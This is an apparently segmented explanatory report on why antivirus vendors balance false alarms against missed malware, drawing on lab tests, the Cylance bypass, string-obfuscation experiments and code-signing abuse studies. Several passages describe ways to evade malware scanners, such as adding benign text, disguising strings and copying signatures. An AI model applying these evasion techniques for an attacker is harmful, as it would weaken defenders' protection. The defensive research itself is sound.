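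False-alarm counts can be compared between products in the same test because all of them scanned the same files. The difference between 2 and 54 is far too large to be luck. The difference between Fortect's 10 and McAfee's 14 could easily be luck, but McAfee gets the penalty and Fortect does not. Some of the 20 products are also not independent of each other, since Bitdefender, Total Defense and VIPRE raised the same four false alarms, and Avast, AVG and Norton raised the same nine.

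In the March test, 15 of the 20 products flagged a harmless package called Thinkgrinder. AV-Comparatives complains that vendors increasingly copy one another, and defend a detection by saying that other engines on a multi-scanner website also flag the file. Vendors also make the excuse that the software is too new, or that few customers use it. The laboratory rejects these arguments because, applied consistently, they would justify flagging almost any harmless program at some point.

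Virus Bulletin, a company that certifies security products, does publish a false-positive limit for its VB100 test, which covers only the static scanner. An earlier version of its *VB100 Methodology* describes a clean set of 100,000 files, drawn at random from a larger collection. A product fails if it flags more than 0.05% of the set, or 50 files. Li and colleagues' detector had a false-positive rate of 1.4%, 28 times that limit, although on a much harder collection of files.

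Virus Bulletin's *VB100 FAQs* explain that the clean set must be large because false positives usually make up well under 0.1% of cases. A test with 100 clean files would almost certainly find none. With 100,000, the laboratory can distinguish a false-positive rate of 1% from one of 0.01%. Tests that imitate a real infection can't use that many cases, because each takes much longer to run. AV-Comparatives' *Real-World Protection Test Methodology* describes a clean set of about 1,000 popular web domains and 100 applications. A product that wrongly blocked one item in 10,000 would have about a 90% chance of handling all 1,100 without a false alarm.

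Changes in Virus Bulletin's certification rules may help explain why vendors fear false alarms more than misses. Under its *VB100 Procedures*, a product once had to detect every item on an industry list of circulating malware and flag no clean files. A later version, *VB100 Methodology*, required a detection rate of 99.5% and a false-positive rate of at most 0.05%. *VB100 for vendors* now requires only 75% detection but keeps the 0.05% limit on false alarms. A static scanner can therefore miss a quarter of the malware and keep its certificate, but it fails a test if it flags more than one harmless file in 2,000. Virus Bulletin reasons that other layers may stop what the static scanner misses. It also grades products, and an A+ requires 99.5% detection, so vendors can't hide a weak scanner.

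AV-TEST uses a much larger clean set. *16 security solutions for Windows 11 clients in companies* (Selinger, 2026) reports that the laboratory copied nearly 1.5 million harmless files onto machines protected by each of 16 business products in March and April 2026. Several products flagged only one file, a rate of less than 0.0001%. All 16 received full marks for this part of the test.

The result is impressive, but it is probably weak evidence of how products treat the rare files that Li and colleagues studied. AV-TEST draws its files from an archive of known harmless software built up over many years, and it removes borderline cases such as password recovery programs. Vendors have had time to learn many of these files. A product could do almost perfectly on this archive and much worse on programs that a customer's own staff wrote last week.

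AV-Comparatives makes a similar distinction in its *Business Security Test March-April 2026* (2026). A product can earn certification only if it raises no false alarms on common business software, and all 16 products met this requirement. On uncommon and non-business software, the laboratory tolerates up to 125 false alarms. It calls its bands for these false alarms an "FP rate", but they too are counts. The table shows six of the products with their malware protection rates from the same test.

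| Product | Malware stopped | False alarms on uncommon software |
|---|---|---|
| Elastic | 100% | 31–65 |
| CrowdStrike | 99.7% | 16–30 |
| Kaspersky | 99.6% | 0–5 |
| Microsoft | 99.3% | 0–5 |
| Trellix | 97.5% | 31–65 |
| K7 | 96.0% | 16–30 |

The trade-off between misses and false alarms applies when a vendor moves the threshold of a single detector, but not across products. Kaspersky stopped more malware than K7 and raised fewer false alarms, so a better detector could improve K7's results on one measure without worsening the other. Trellix had a technical fault during the test, which explains some of its misses. The protection rates also include behavioural detection, because AV-Comparatives runs any file that the scanner lets through.

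### MITRE's evaluations

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, evaluates products that companies use to detect and block intrusions. Its staff imitate the methods of known hacking groups and record how each product responds. For the 2025 round, which included eleven vendors, MITRE (2025) announced that it had adjusted its assessment of detection to favour "high-fidelity alerts" that give security staff something to act on. It wanted to reduce alert fatigue, in which staff receive so many alerts that they stop examining them properly. Forrester's *Go Beyond The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluation* had described the number of alerts from some vendors in the previous round as "ridiculous".

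False alarms in this setting mostly waste an analyst's time. A laboratory that counts wrongly flagged programs is measuring something else, so the two kinds of results aren't interchangeable. MITRE doesn't rank the products or explain in its announcement how it counts false positives, and vendors present the results in their own terms. CrowdStrike (2025) advertised 100% detection, 100% protection and "zero false positives". TechSpective's *MITRE Doesn't Pick Winners* (2025) called that result impressive on its face, but observed that with enough caveats almost every vendor can claim to have won. Zero false positives means little without the number of harmless events the product could have wrongly flagged, just as 54 false alarms mean little without the size of the clean set.

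### Do vendors have more to lose from a false alarm than from a miss?

A false alarm is arguably worse for a vendor than a missed file. A user who can't open a familiar program knows immediately that something is wrong, and the warning carries the vendor's name. When a product misses malware, the user may never find out, because much malware tries to stay hidden. If the user does find out, the criminals get much of the blame, and the vendor can point out that other products missed the file too. A false alarm can also affect more people. One bad rule about a common file can disable thousands of machines in an hour, as McAfee's did, while a missed file often affects only one. Li and colleagues found that 86% of known malware files in 2015 existed on a single machine. This comparison somewhat understates the harm of a miss, because a scanner that misses one variant may miss many related variants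 too.

On this account, a vendor would rather miss an unusual piece of malware than flag an unusual harmless program, and would tolerate some simple ways to evade its scanner.

However, vendors also lose awards for missing malware. In the AV-TEST comparison, five of the 16 products lost half a point for incomplete protection, and none lost points for false alarms. AV-Comparatives requires the business products it tests to stop at least 90% of malware. A company that suffers a ransomware attack has an obvious reason to replace its antivirus product, and it will know about the attack because the attackers demand payment.

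According to AV-Comparatives, some vendors play down the risk of false alarms and exaggerate the risk of malware, and loose detection rules make a high malware score easy to achieve. The laboratory tests for false alarms partly to stop vendors from tuning their products that way. Such testing would hardly be necessary if vendors feared false alarms as much as the incentive argument supposes.

The settings that vendors choose also give some evidence of how much they fear false alarms. AV-Comparatives let vendors configure their products for its 2026 business tests, provided they kept the same settings throughout. CrowdStrike set its product to "Extra Aggressive", ESET chose "Aggressive" for its detection responses, and Elastic used an aggressive malware threshold. All three raised more false alarms on uncommon software than Kaspersky or Microsoft did. A customer with different settings would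 get different results, and vendors may be bolder in a test than in the versions they ship, but these choices are hard to reconcile with the idea that vendors in general are strongly averse to false alarms.

Vendors seem to fear false alarms only on common software. No vendor in the business test flagged any common business program, whereas on rare programs the consumer products raised between 2 and 54 false alarms. Nine vendors exceeded 10 despite a penalty for doing so. Customers who use only well-known programs may never notice the difference, which would explain why those vendors can tolerate the extra false alarms.

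Nobody has published the figures that would settle the matter, such as how many customers leave after a false alarm and how many leave after an infection. The awards are only a rough substitute, and the tests behind them can leave out adversarial malware because laboratories collect malware that is already in circulation. AV-TEST's larger malware set, for example, consists of files that had been on the internet for days, which vendors should already know. A copy altered to get past one particular product will not be in the set unless a real attacker has released it, so a vendor can miss every unreleased copy and keep all its awards.

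## Why do hashes, signatures and allowlists suit that demand?

A file hash identifies one exact file, so it is the safest way to allow a common harmless program or to block known malware without affecting anything else. Song and colleagues describe file hashes and allowlists of harmless strings as simple features that can help a scanner stay accurate at a low false-positive rate. Such features are also quick to check and easy to trace, and a vendor can withdraw one without rebuilding anything else.

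### Precision

SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns any file into a number of 256 bits, which has about 1.2 × 10^77 possible values. Suppose vendors hashed ten billion different files. Those files form about 5 × 10^19 pairs, and each pair has one chance in 1.2 × 10^77 of sharing a hash. The chance that even one pair matches by accident is about

(5 × 10^19) / (1.2 × 10^77) ≈ 4 × 10^−58

or 4 in 10^58. If all ten billion files were harmless, a classifier with a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, the rate Kaspersky chose for its network, would wrongly flag 100,000 of them. When a hash blocklist flags a harmless file, the cause is almost certainly that someone put the file on the list by mistake.

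Some scanners use shorter hashes. *From Malware Signatures to Anti-Virus Assisted Attacks* (Wressnegger, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) mentions checksums such as CRC32, which has only 32 bits. With a blocklist of a million CRC32 values, about one harmless file in 4,300 would match by chance, so a scanner would need another check, such as the file's length. Wressnegger and colleagues consider accidental matches no problem in practice. However, researchers can construct two different files with the same MD5 or SHA-1 hash, so an allowlist should use a newer function.

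A longer byte pattern matches fewer files by chance. If the bytes in files were random, a particular 4-byte pattern would appear in about one in 4,300 files of a million bytes, and an 8-byte pattern in about one in 18 trillion. Real programs are far from random, though. Compilers put the same library code into thousands of unrelated programs, and a pattern taken from that code will flag all of them, however long it is. A vendor that gets complaints about a signature can make it longer or more specific, or delete it.

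### Speed, explanations and withdrawals

To check a hash, a scanner reads the file once and looks up one number, and the lookup takes hardly any longer as the list grows. Signatures should scale well too, because standard algorithms search for many patterns in a single pass. However, when Katz and Livshits (2018), in *Security*, scanned a 248 MB file with ClamAV, the scanning time rose roughly in proportion to the number of signatures. Some of that rise may be the time ClamAV takes to load its signatures. Wressnegger and colleagues found that startup accounts for most of a scanner's running time, and a product that stays in memory starts up only once.

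False alarms from hashes and signatures are also easy to trace, because an analyst can look up the entry that matched and the malware it came from. When a classifier raises a false alarm, its developers have to find out whether the fault lies in the training data or in the model, which is difficult if nobody can interpret the model. Kaspersky's *Machine Learning for Malware Detection*, an undated white paper, gives this as one reason a malware model has to be interpretable.

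Maintainers can remove a faulty entry without affecting any other verdict. Katz and Livshits describe a rule for Snort, a program that inspects network traffic, that was meant to catch suspicious file transfers but also flagged ordinary email. A user complained in April 2016, and the maintainers excluded email traffic from the rule within two days.

Commercial vendors can work much faster. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of content in its product. Sensor Content, which includes the machine-learning models on the device, ships only with a new release of the software. Rapid Response Content goes out from the cloud when the company needs to react to a new threat. The faulty update that caused the July 2024 outage was Rapid Response Content. According to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, a news report on the review, the company published the update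 at 04:09 UTC and reverted it 78 minutes later. Machines that came online after that were unaffected. A vendor can stop a bad rule from spreading within an hour or two, but withdrawing the rule doesn't repair the computers it has already damaged.

### What the signatures look for

Vendors treat their signatures as trade secrets, but an outsider can reconstruct many of them by changing malware and rescanning it. Wressnegger and colleagues split each malware file into parts, altered all the bytes in one part, and scanned the file again. If the scanner still flagged it, they concluded that the part was irrelevant; otherwise, they split the part further until they found the bytes that mattered. When nearly every byte in a large region mattered, they inferred that the scanner used a hash of that region.

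They applied this method to ClamAV and four commercial products, using 9,969 malware samples that all five detected. On average, 54% of the inferred signatures were hashes and 38% were simple byte patterns. The method could not explain the other 8%. Without ClamAV, which relies heavily on hashes, the counts for the four commercial products work out at about 41% hashes, 46% byte patterns and 13% unexplained. The products differed widely. One used byte patterns for 92% of its signatures and had a single hash, while another used hashes for 62%.

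The percentages count malware labels rather than files. A hash of a whole file covers only that file, whereas a byte pattern can cover a large family, so hashes probably made up a smaller share of detections than of signatures. Every scanner already detected the samples, which probably favours hashes and specific patterns over general rules. The study is also ten years old, so it doesn't show how today's products divide detection among these methods.

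Some of the patterns clearly reflected an analyst's understanding of the malware. One matched the loop a malware family used to decrypt its hidden code. Another matched a check that several backdoors (programs that give an attacker remote access) use to detect a well-known sandbox. Many others matched images and other resources, compressed data, or lists of imported functions. An analyst can trace such a match to its source, but the matching bytes may have nothing to do with what makes the program malicious.

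Wressnegger and colleagues also inserted the patterns into harmless Windows programs such as Calculator and Paint. On average, 68% of the patterns still triggered the scanner, ranging from 23% to 95% across products, so most signatures ignored where in a file the bytes appeared. Such signatures cause few false alarms in ordinary use, because harmless programs seldom contain those bytes, but someone can cause one on purpose. A later version of the study, *Automatically Inferring Malware Signatures for Anti-Virus Assisted Attacks* (Wressnegger, Freeman and colleagues, 2017), mentions a 2014 case involving the Bitcoin blockchain, the public record of Bitcoin transactions. Microsoft's antivirus removed users' copies as malware because the file contained bytes from an old DOS virus.

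### Blocklists and allowlists fail in opposite directions

Changing one byte of a file changes its hash, so the file no longer matches any list. This can help an attacker whose malware was on a blocklist, because the scanner may miss the altered copy. If the file was a trusted program on an allowlist, the scanner inspects the altered copy like any unknown file. This is what a defender wants, because the change might be malicious code that someone has added.

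An allowlist can also match loosely, for example by accepting any file that resembles a listed one or contains a listed string. Changing a malicious file can then get it accepted, whereas under exact matching a change stops a file from matching.

| List | How it matches | What someone changes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Exact hash | One byte of known malware | No match, so the list no longer catches the malware |
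| Allowlist | Exact hash | One byte of a trusted program | No match, so the program loses its protection and the scanner inspects it |
| Blocklist | Resemblance or contained strings | One byte of known malware | Usually still a match, so the scanner still flags it |
| Allowlist | Resemblance or contained strings | Malware, by adding material from a trusted program | Possibly a match, so the scanner may treat the malware as harmless |

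Loose matching makes a blocklist harder to evade and an allowlist easier to abuse. To pass an allowlist of exact hashes, an attacker would have to produce malware with the same hash as a trusted file, which nobody knows how to do with SHA-256. If the allowlist matches loosely, the attacker only has to copy the features it checks.

Song and colleagues mention file hashes and allowlisted strings together, but the two carry different risks. If a hash blocklist misses an altered file, the product's other layers can still catch it, so the attacker has evaded only one check. An allowlist of harmless strings can overrule the other layers and clear malware they would have caught, which is roughly how the attack on Cylance worked.

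Exact allowlists have a serious drawback because harmless files change too. Every new version of a program needs a new entry, and the rare files that Li and colleagues studied may exist on only one machine. A vendor that wants to avoid false alarms on such files has a reason to loosen its allowlist, even though a looser list is easier to abuse.

Loosening a blocklist carries a different risk, that the scanner may flag harmless files that resemble malware. According to its white paper, Kaspersky loosened its own anyway because malware authors had begun generating new variants automatically on their servers, and hundreds of thousands of malicious samples appeared every day. Analysts could not write rules fast enough, and minor changes to the malware defeated the existing ones. Kaspersky therefore adopted similarity hashes, which usually give the same value for nearly identical files.

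### How vendors repair a model that is already in use

A vendor can delete a single hash without affecting other files, but raising an ordinary classifier's threshold or retraining it to fix one mistake can change the verdict on any file. According to Raff, Filar and Holt (2020), in *Getting Passive Aggressive About False Positives*, most vendors collect complaints from customers, encourage them to put the affected files on an allowlist, and release a new model about once a quarter in the hope that it will get those files right. The paper cites no source for this, though Filar worked at Elastic, a security vendor.

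In their own case, a model that detected malicious macros in Office documents wrongly flagged 58 harmless files, most of them from two commercial financial tools. Several new versions of the model did not fix the problem. An allowlist of hashes didn't help much because a document's hash changes whenever someone edits and saves it. Raising the threshold didn't help either, because the 58 files' scores ranged from near 0% to near 100%. A threshold high enough to clear them all would have cleared almost everything else.

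Raff and colleagues tested a way for each customer to correct the model locally. They used a neural network to turn each file into a list of numbers, x, and a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. If w is the list of weights, the score is w·x, and a positive score means malicious. Let y be −1 for a harmless file and +1 for a malicious one. When a user reports a false alarm, the weights change to:

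w_new = w + τ·y·x, where τ = (1 − y(w·x)) / ‖x‖²

Here ‖x‖² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in x. The formula gives the smallest change in the weights that moves the file firmly to the correct side. The method is called passive-aggressive learning because it leaves the weights unchanged when the verdict is right and fully corrects the error when the verdict is wrong.

Suppose the weights are (1, 0.5) and a harmless file has the numbers (1, 2). Its score is 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, so the model wrongly flags it. Then τ = (1 + 2)/5 = 0.6, and the new weights are (1 − 0.6 × 1, 0.5 − 0.6 × 2) = (0.4, −0.7). The file now scores 0.4 − 1.4 = −1, which means harmless. Another file, with the numbers (2, −1), is unrelated to the reported one, and its score stays at 1.5. The correction has the most effect on files that resemble the reported one.

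They showed the 58 files to the model one at a time in random order, correcting it after each mistake, and repeated this 200 times.

| Model | Macro malware caught | Of the 58 harmless files, wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's original model (decision trees) | 99.7% | 58 |
| Adjustable model, never corrected | 58% | 34 |
| Adjustable model, corrected after each mistake | 28% (58% with a new threshold) | 2.5 on average |

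The corrections worked well, and the model never needed more than five. They also made it more lenient towards everything else, so it caught only 28% of the malware in a separate test set, while its false-positive rate on that set fell from about 0.1% to about 0.001%. Lowering the threshold until that rate returned to 0.1% brought detection back to 58%, and the model still cleared all 58 files. A vendor can do this in seconds, without seeing the customer's documents, if the customer sends back the new weights.

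The large drop in detection comes from switching models at all, since the original model catches nearly all macro malware and the adjustable one catches little more than half. Raff and colleagues argue that this is better than having customers turn the detector off because they are tired of false alarms. They propose keeping the original model for everyone else and returning affected customers to it when a new version classifies their files correctly.

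The result may also overstate how well the method works. Most of the 58 files came from two tools and were probably similar to each other, so one correction could fix many of them. A customer with false alarms on unrelated programs would probably need more corrections, and each could reduce detection somewhat. The method also depends on users reporting files correctly, since a user who reports real malware as harmless would teach the model to miss it. Raff and colleagues built a check that estimates the damage from a correction before accepting it, and in a test with deliberately wrong labels its estimates closely followed the real damage.

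Vendors' documents support only part of this account. Kaspersky's white paper recommends "regularly retraining" models and issuing updates between retrainings, but that doesn't establish a quarterly schedule. CrowdStrike says its models change only with a new software release, which suggests that whole models change more slowly than rules. Neither document shows how often vendors ask customers to allowlist files, and practice may have changed since 2020.

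Kaspersky also describes a design that avoids some of the problem. A similarity hash first sorts files into groups. If a group contains only malware or only harmless files, any file that falls into it gets that label. If the group is mixed, a small classifier trained for it labels the file. After a false alarm, Kaspersky can withdraw or retrain one classifier without changing the others, so a machine-learning system gains some of the convenience of a list. Kaspersky does not train classifiers for groups with too many popular harmless files and relies on other detection methods there.

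### Fast response as a substitute for robustness

A vendor that can add a new rule within hours may not need a scanner that resists small changes. If an attacker alters some malware and infects a few customers, the vendor can then block the new version for everyone else. This hypothesis is close to Song and colleagues' second one, that vendors concentrate on current malware, because a vendor working this way has little reason to prepare for altered files that no customer has encountered.

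Some vendors have tried to respond both faster and more broadly. Trend Micro's *A Machine Learning Model for Detecting Malware Outbreaks* describes a model that learns to recognise an outbreak from a single sample. In the company's simulation, it caught 99.1% of the malware at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. That false-positive rate is twice the limit in Virus Bulletin's test of static scanners, so the company would probably have to accept a lower detection rate to use such a model on its own.

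G and Faloutsos, in *MalFusion* (2024), measured how quickly scanners respond to altered malware. They compiled 13 malicious programs for the ARM and MIPS processors used in routers and other connected devices, with various compilers and settings. They uploaded the files to VirusTotal, which scanned them with 71 engines, and counted a file as detected if at least eight flagged it. They then disguised the text strings in the source code, such as status messages, and made the programs restore the original text when they ran. The average number of engines that flagged a file fell from about 25 or more to fewer than three, and none of the altered files counted as detected.

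Two weeks later, at least eight engines flagged 99.3% of the altered files in the larger of their two sets, and the average was back above 20. The researchers then added code that did nothing useful, and at least 97.9% of those files passed. The engines were detecting all of these within six weeks. Two months after the first experiment, the researchers disguised the original strings in a slightly different way, and every file passed again, because the engines could detect the files altered earlier but not the method of altering them.

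Uploading the files to VirusTotal gave the vendors copies, which probably sped up their response. A real attacker would avoid uploading new malware, and a vendor might not receive a copy until the malware had infected a customer. But installed products have cloud checks that VirusTotal's engines may lack, and these could respond much faster, as Microsoft's did with the Bad Rabbit ransomware. The study's two-week figure is therefore a poor guide to how long a particular product's customers would be exposed. The result may not apply to Windows programs either.

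Learning this quickly also caused false alarms. G and Faloutsos put strings from malware into a harmless 41-line sorting program that no engine had flagged. On average, about 23 engines then flagged it, and a year later about 36 did. When they used disguised strings they had invented themselves, the number rose from about seven to about 23 over a year. Some vendors had evidently turned the invented text into a signature and not removed it. Kaspersky reports that people have also caused false alarms on purpose. They submitted clean files containing features of malware to services such as VirusTotal, one scanner wrongly flagged them, and other vendors copied the mistake.

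Engines that caught more of the malware, altered or not, were also more likely to flag the doctored sorting programs. Each of the best engines wrongly flagged at least 20% of the sorting programs that contained the original malware strings, and most of these engines flagged at least 80%. This fits the idea that a scanner has to accept more false alarms to catch more malware. But this is weak evidence about ordinary software, because all the harmless files came from one tiny program and normal programs don't contain a collection of malware's messages. The engines may just have relied on the same strings in both tests.

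Old rules can add to false alarms even if each was precise when the vendor wrote it. Katz and Livshits studied nearly nine years of updates to a public set of Snort rules and found that the maintainers added far more rules than they removed. In a simulation, they turned rules down when the attacks they targeted became rare, and turned them up again if the attacks returned. This removed about 20% of the false alarms but also missed a moderate number of attacks. Katz and Livshits consider such a reactive approach suitable for mass attacks, but expect sophisticated attackers who choose their targets to get past most defences anyway.

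A fast response protects only the people whom the malware reaches later. Most of the known malware files in Li and colleagues' data existed on only one machine, so blocklisting the hash of such a file would protect nobody else. To protect others, the vendor needs a broader rule that also catches the next variant, and a broader rule is more likely to flag harmless files.

Exact lists don't help with files that nobody has seen before, which include most program files when they first appear. These files match no entry, whether they are harmless or malicious, so the classifier and the layers after it have to classify them.

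## How can avoiding false alarms let malware through?

A vendor can avoid false alarms by giving files credit for resembling harmless software. It can also raise a classifier's threshold or leave out a rule that would flag too many harmless files. Attackers exploit the credit by adding harmless-looking material to malware. A higher threshold or a missing rule lets some malware through unchanged, and attackers have less to change in the rest.

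### Credit for looking harmless

Take a made-up classifier that adds up the evidence in a file and flags any file that scores above 2. It uses three weights:

| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Packed code | +2 |
| Functions that can tamper with other running programs | +3 |
| Each piece of text typical of well-known software | −0.5 |

A piece of malware with packed code, tampering functions and no familiar text scores 2 + 3 = 5, so the classifier flags it. A harmless game can have the same two suspicious features, because its publisher packed it to make copying harder and its anti-cheating code interferes with other programs. If the game also contains eight pieces of familiar text, it scores 5 − 8 × 0.5 = 1 and passes. Without the negative weight on familiar text, it would score 5 and the player would get a false alarm.

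If an attacker adds the same eight pieces of text to the malware, its score also drops to 1. The packed code and the tampering functions are still there and still add 5 points, but the text takes away 4. More generally, let M be the total from the suspicious features, h the credit for each added piece, and t the threshold. The number of pieces the attacker needs is

n = (M − t) / h

which is (5 − 2) / 0.5 = 6 in this example.

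Moving the threshold can't separate the altered malware from the game, because they have the same features and so get the same score. The vendor has to flag both or neither until it finds a feature that distinguishes them. Dropping the negative weight would catch the malware, and researchers have built models in which added content can never lower a file's score, but the scanner would then flag the game too.

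Added content can also work without any such credit, because many features are averages over the whole file. Suppose a classifier treats a high share of encrypted data as suspicious, and 60 KB of a 100 KB malicious file is encrypted. Adding 200 KB of ordinary text cuts the share from 60% to 20%, although nobody designed the classifier to reward ordinary text. Song and colleagues got malware past EMBER and MalConv by adding a lot of harmless content, and dilution could explain that as well as credit could. An attack that works by adding content therefore doesn't prove that a vendor accepted the weakness to avoid false alarms.

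Spammers were already using the method on email filters by 2005. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek (2005) describe the "good word" attack, in which a spammer adds words typical of legitimate email to a spam message, as one of the most common ways around statistical filters. These filters learn which words are more frequent in spam and which in legitimate mail, so the added words lower the message's spam score, just as the familiar text does in the example. Lowd and Meek tested passive attacks, in which the spammer chooses words without feedback, and active attacks, in which the spammer can send test messages and see which ones the filter blocks.

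The added words help only if the filter counts them as evidence that a message is legitimate. According to Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), Lowd and Meek found that adding random or common words did not work against a naive Bayes filter, which treats each word as a separate piece of evidence. The article also describes a defence that other researchers had proposed, in which the filter ignores how common words are distributed and gives full weight only to words that an outsider would probably not guess the recipient uses. These might include the names of the recipient's colleagues.

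That defence works because each person's mail is different. But an antivirus vendor normally ships the same model to all its customers, so an attacker can install a copy and look for features that make a file seem more benign on every customer's machine.

### The Cylance bypass

The best-known case of a commercial scanner giving certain files extra trust dates from July 2019. CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product from Cylance, then owned by BlackBerry, used a neural network to classify programs. Two researchers at Skylight Cyber, an Australian security firm, found that its model strongly favoured files resembling one video game, which they never named publicly. When they added text from the game to known malware, the product usually classified the malware as harmless.

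Ashkenazy, one of the two researchers, told SearchSecurity that the analysis, attack and write-up took about a week altogether (*Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*). They published on 18 July without warning Cylance first because they did not regard the weakness as a software vulnerability.

Accounts differ on how often the method worked. Skylight, in a summary reprinted by the AI Incident Database, claims success on all of the ten most common malware programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger set of 384. SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass* gives over 83% for the same 384 files. The CERT Coordination Center, which publishes notes on software vulnerabilities, gives about 85% in *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) and adds that Cylance measured 50% in its own tests. The center did not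 try to settle the difference, but judged that an attacker would need little effort at either rate, since adding text does not require rewriting the malware.

Cylance objected to Skylight's description of the method as a "universal bypass". According to SecurityWeek, the company called it a technique that got past one of its anti-malware components in certain circumstances. The objection has some force, because the percentages describe verdicts on files and don't measure how often another component would have stopped the malware once it ran. But they are still very high for a change that an unskilled attacker could make.

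The company had a fix within three days and described it as having three parts. Each would change the made-up example in a different way:

| What Cylance changed | Effect in the example |
|---|---|
| The software that extracts features now checks for signs of tampering | The added text no longer counts |
| The model detects when certain features carry too much weight | The credit for familiar text has a limit |
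| The company removed the features that were easiest to manipulate | The weight of −0.5 disappears |

All three reduce the credit that harmless-looking content can earn, so they could also raise false alarms on the game or on other software that relied on that credit. Neither Cylance's description of the fix nor CERT/CC's note gives a false-positive rate from before or after the fix, so outsiders can't tell whether it raised that rate, or by how much. Cylance could also have protected the game's files by adding their hashes to an allowlist.

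Cylance declared the problem "fully remediated". CERT/CC expected the patch to stop the particular text that Skylight had used and to make similar methods harder to find, but thought the remaining features would "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". It based this on successful attacks on similar neural networks in other areas, such as face recognition, and acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence on whether program files were as easy to manipulate. Attacks on research models by Song and colleagues and by Ling and colleagues have since supplied such evidence.

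CERT/CC also advised vendors to keep using signatures and rules alongside machine learning, because it expected machine learning to remain open to manipulation. This reason for keeping simple features is unrelated to false alarms. A byte pattern from the malicious part of a file still matches after someone adds harmless text elsewhere, and one match is normally enough for a verdict, however much harmless content the file contains.

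Cylance seems to have intended some form of special treatment, since the CERT Coordination Center states that the company made some unusual design choices to give the model an allowlisting function. SC Media, a security trade publication, wrote that Cylance's programmers had allowlisted some of the game's files "perhaps" to avoid false positives. That is a sensible guess, because games often have protected code and other features that look suspicious. The obvious alternative, that the allowlist was meant to save scanning time, fits poorly because the attack worked on features the product had already extracted for scoring. The motive is still an inference, so the case is better evidence that added trust can be abused than that pressure to avoid false alarms led a vendor to add it.

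### Trust in digital signatures

A digital signature can also count in a file's favor. The publisher makes the signature with a private key, and a company called a certificate authority vouches for the publisher's identity by issuing a certificate.

An allowlist of publishers helps to avoid false alarms on harmless files that a vendor has never seen because, unlike an allowlist of hashes, it covers new files that those publishers digitally sign. *Certified Malware* (Kim, Kwon and Dumitras, 2017) notes that some antivirus engines allowlist files by publisher for this reason, and that Symantec strongly recommended that developers sign their software to prevent false positives. Unlike in the Cylance case, a vendor's own advice documents the link with false alarms.

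An attacker can try to get the same credit by copying a legitimate program's signature into malware. The copy is invalid because the signed hash belongs to a different file, and any product that checks the hash will detect the mismatch. Kim and colleagues examined 153,853 signed files and identified 325 as malware, counting only files that at least 20 VirusTotal engines flagged. Of these, 136 had malformed signatures. In 101 of those, the signature did not match the file, which usually means someone copied it.

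To test whether such signatures helped malware evade detection, the researchers took five unsigned ransomware samples that 56 to 58 engines detected. They made ten new files by adding two different copied signatures to each sample, one at a time. Thirty-four engines that had detected the originals missed at least one of the new files. Three of them missed eight, Microsoft and Symantec missed two each, and Kaspersky missed one. The average detection rate fell by 20.7%.

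Kim and colleagues believe this happens because antivirus products use signatures to decide which files to scan first or skip, so that scanning slows the computer down less, and because many products check the signatures incorrectly. They reported the problem to the vendors. Two confirmed it, and one of those planned to fix it. For the other 32 products, the explanation is a guess based on their verdicts. Some engines may have missed the new copies only because adding a signature changes the file's hash. Kim and colleagues don't describe adding meaningless data of the same size instead, which would have separated the two effects. With only five original samples, even a few hash-based detections could add several products to the list of affected products.

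The false-positive trade-off explains little of why some products accepted copied signatures. A vendor that checks signatures properly can still trust legitimate publishers, because their signatures are valid. Checking takes some computing time, but it shouldn't add many false alarms. Vendors could therefore fix this fault and keep the benefits of the allowlist.

Malware with a valid signature is a harder problem. Kim and colleagues found 189 malware files correctly signed with 111 certificates. They concluded that attackers had probably stolen the private keys for 72 of the certificates, and that certificate authorities had issued another 27 to people using a false or stolen identity. In a few cases the publisher unknowingly signed the malware. One virus infected developers' programming tools, and the developers then signed and distributed infected programs. The researchers found the virus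 on about 93,000 machines, only 180 of which belonged to the affected developers.

Checking the signature cannot catch these files. The vendor could stop trusting the stolen certificate, but its owner has usually signed harmless programs with it too, and they would also lose their protection. Certificate authorities face a similar choice when they revoke a certificate, because they have to pick the date from which its signatures stop being valid. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, carried the signature of a legitimate hardware company. The authority revoked the certificate from the date the worm was signed, which also invalidated every harmless program the company had signed after that date. With a later date, the worm's signature would have remained valid.

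A much larger study, *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), shows that the problem has continued. It collected 3.2 million signed malicious files, of which about 1.3 million were malware and the rest unwanted programs such as adware. It identified 43,286 abused certificates and sorted the abuse into five types: invalid signatures, certificates from untrusted issuers, stolen keys, stolen identities and invented identities.

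| | 2017 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Signed malware files | 325 | 1,330,838 |
| With an invalid signature | 136 (42%) | 1,092,762 (82%) |
| Certificates from trusted authorities that signed malware | 111 | 11,797 |
| Of these, revoked | 27 (24%) | 2,072 (18%) |

The rows are only roughly comparable. Zhao and colleagues counted a file as malicious if three engines flagged it, whereas the 2017 study required 20, so the newer collection probably contains more harmless files that a few engines flagged by mistake. The collections also cover different sources and years. The high share of invalid signatures does not necessarily mean that attackers copied a million signatures on purpose. When a virus inserts itself into a signed program, the signature stops matching, and the result looks much like a copied signature.

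Revocation remains rare, and for many certificates it has become impossible. Windows accepts a revocation notice only if the authority can still sign it with its own issuing certificate. Once that certificate has expired or the authority has closed, nobody can revoke the certificates below it, which Zhao and colleagues call "ghost certificates". Of 9,725 abused, unrevoked certificates, 3,789 (39%) were ghost certificates. At the time of the study, 91,346 malware files still passed Microsoft's signature check, so an antivirus product that relied on that check alone would trust them.

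After the theft, 78% of the stolen certificates were still used to sign harmless files. An antivirus vendor that blocked everything from such a publisher would therefore flag legitimate software, but if it kept trusting the publisher, it would also trust files signed by the thief. The vendor can avoid both problems by judging each file separately, but then the signature no longer helps it assess files nobody has seen before.

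However, the 2026 data don't show that a valid signature gets malware past most scanners. On average, 34 to 41 engines flagged each file, depending on whether the attackers had stolen a key, stolen an identity or made one up. Zhao and colleagues had no matching set of unsigned malware for comparison, and their collection excluded files that fewer than three engines flagged.

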